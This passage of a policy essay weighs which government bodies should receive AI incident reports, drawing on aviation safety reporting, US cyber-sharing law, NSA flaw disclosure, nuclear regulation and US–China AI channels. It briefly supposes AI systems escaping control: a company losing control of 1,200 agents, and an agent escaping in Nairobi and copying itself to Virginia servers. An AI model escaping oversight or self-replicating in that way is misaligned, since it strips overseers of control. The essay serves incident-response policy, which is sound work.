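4. If the FAA later finds that the person broke a rule by mistake, it generally waives the penalty, provided that they reported within ten days and had no recent violations.

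NASA's promise of confidentiality doesn't cover reports of crimes or accidents, which it passes on with names attached. NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early years and more than 8,000 a month recently, for a total of over two million.

Air traffic grew over the same period and filing a report became much easier, so this is weaker evidence for using a body without enforcement powers than it looks. The FAA also runs a newer programme with airlines and unions in which its own inspectors help review each report. Staff file large numbers of reports there too, because the FAA has agreed not to punish most honest mistakes, and that promise seems to matter more than who receives the report.

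The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 similarly protects companies that share technical signs of a cyberattack from lawsuits and antitrust claims. Regulators generally can't use what a company shares under the Act to punish it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which is not mainly a regulator, runs the government's automatic system for exchanging these signs.

Homeland Security's inspector general found that the number of signs shared through the system fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because a single federal agency had stopped contributing over its own security concerns. The fall is a poor measure of companies' willingness to report, since one participant could affect the total so much, but it does show that legal protection alone isn't enough to sustain sharing.

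The law has also become unreliable, so a company lawyer would hesitate to depend on its protection. Congress let it lapse at the end of September 2025 and restored it in November. A spending law of early 2026 extended it only to 30 September 2026, so the protection continues after that date only if Congress renews it again.

Congress decided that voluntary sharing was not enough. A 2022 law will require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours once CISA's detailed rules take effect. To protect those who report, the law limits how regulators and courts can use the reports.

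AI companies have similar fears. The Federation of American Scientists thought that worries about trade secrets and liability could stop a company from telling the authorities about a dangerous AI capability. It saw NIST, the standards agency, as a possible recipient for these reports, partly because it isn't a regulator. The Federation also proposed exempting the reports from freedom-of-information requests, and noted that Homeland Security could hold its working groups in private. Civil agencies can therefore be secretive too, and some measures that encourage companies to report also keep the reports from the public.

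No study has compared how much AI companies tell different kinds of government body, so this section relies on evidence from aviation and cybersecurity. Aviation's model of confidential reporting suits an engineer who notices a problem better than it suits the company. A pilot can stay anonymous because thousands of airline crews make the same kinds of mistake. But only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, and anyone in the industry could probably guess which one had lost control of 1,200 agents. A confidential line for staff, run by a body that can't punish them, would complement a legal duty on companies to report serious incidents.

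### Agencies that use AI and also police it

The NSA looks for flaws in software both to protect American networks and to break into foreign ones, and the two jobs can conflict. According to press reports, it used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years and told Microsoft only after someone stole the tool it had built to exploit the flaw. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. Two months later the WannaCry attack, which used the stolen tool, disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 NHS trusts. The hospitals could have installed the fix before the attack, but they would have had years to do so instead of weeks if the NSA had told Microsoft earlier.

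The US government has a formal process for deciding which security flaws to disclose, and the NSA has said that it discloses more than 90% of those it finds. The government will face the same choice when AI models find flaws in large numbers. An agency that discovers an unusually useful flaw has a reason to tell defenders, but it may also want to use the flaw secretly first.

Nuclear power is the classic precedent for separating these roles. From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission encouraged civil nuclear power and regulated its safety, while also making nuclear weapons. Critics said it was too lenient with the reactors it was promoting. In 1974 Congress abolished it and gave civil reactor licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Research and weapons went to a separate agency, which became part of the Energy Department in 1977.

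The split helped, but it did not solve the problem immediately. After the Three Mile Island reactor accident in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional attitude had survived in the new regulator. Congress had also left the weapons plants out of the split. The Energy Department kept regulating the safety of its own factories, largely in secret, until the FBI raided the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado in 1989 over environmental crimes. The company that ran the plant pleaded guilty and paid $18.5 million. The weapons plants had neither the outside regulator nor the public hearings that civil reactors had, and their contamination took much longer to become public.

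*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) points out that Cold War nuclear analysts established levels of acceptable risk that engineers still use for defence systems. Governments have not agreed on such levels for AI, so an agency that wants to use a model has considerable freedom to decide how much risk is acceptable.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 is only partly relevant here, because the Pentagon was acting as a customer rather than as a regulator going easy on a dangerous product. It wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which threatened the company's business with defence contractors, and Anthropic sued.

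Emil Michael, who argued the Pentagon's side, is now building the system through which AI companies will report their incidents. He can't fine them, but he works for the Pentagon, a customer that has shown it can hurt a supplier in other ways. A company might reasonably wonder whether an embarrassing report would affect its next contract.

At his confirmation hearing in July, Clayton said that "it's difficult to be both operations and oversight", MeriTalk reported. He was talking about the intelligence agencies, but the point applies equally to AI.

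Civil bodies can also have reasons to withhold information. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced both the security institute's new name and an agreement with Anthropic to help the economy grow. Officials who want a company's investment may be reluctant to publish bad news about its models, even when security doesn't require secrecy.

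### Allies and rivals

Security channels let allies act quickly, but they include few countries. The Five Eyes cyber agencies could issue a joint warning about AI-assisted attacks in June 2026 because they already share secrets every day. The civil network of AI institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024, has a wider membership. Its ten founding members were four of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States) and six others (the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea). Members have tested models together in several languages and compared their methods, which is easier when nobody needs a clearance. In late 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name in favour of measurement and evaluation.

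The network cannot make anyone act, and running joint tests is very different from handling an emergency. If an AI agent escaped in Nairobi and copied itself to servers in Virginia, the institutes could help explain its behaviour, but somebody else would have to get the servers switched off.

China is not a member, so the United States has to deal with it separately. In May 2024, White House and State Department officials met Chinese diplomats in Geneva to discuss AI risks. That November, the two countries' presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, Axios reported that the countries had agreed, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. Washington called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement.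 Daws reports that an expert at the Council on Foreign Relations has listed dialogue with China among the priorities for Clayton's Force.

These agreements came from presidents and diplomats, so they don't show whether spies or scientists negotiate better. An earlier crisis is more informative. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled three sets of military talks. It also suspended cooperation on climate change, drugs and crime, so civil channels were no safer than military ones once relations had broken down.

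The choice of channel probably matters more for what each side will say. A call about a stolen model or an attack on a power grid belongs with security officials, who can judge what the other side intends. After an accident, the two sides need to exchange technical details quickly, but a Chinese engineer has good reason to be careful about describing a faulty model to an American intelligence chief.
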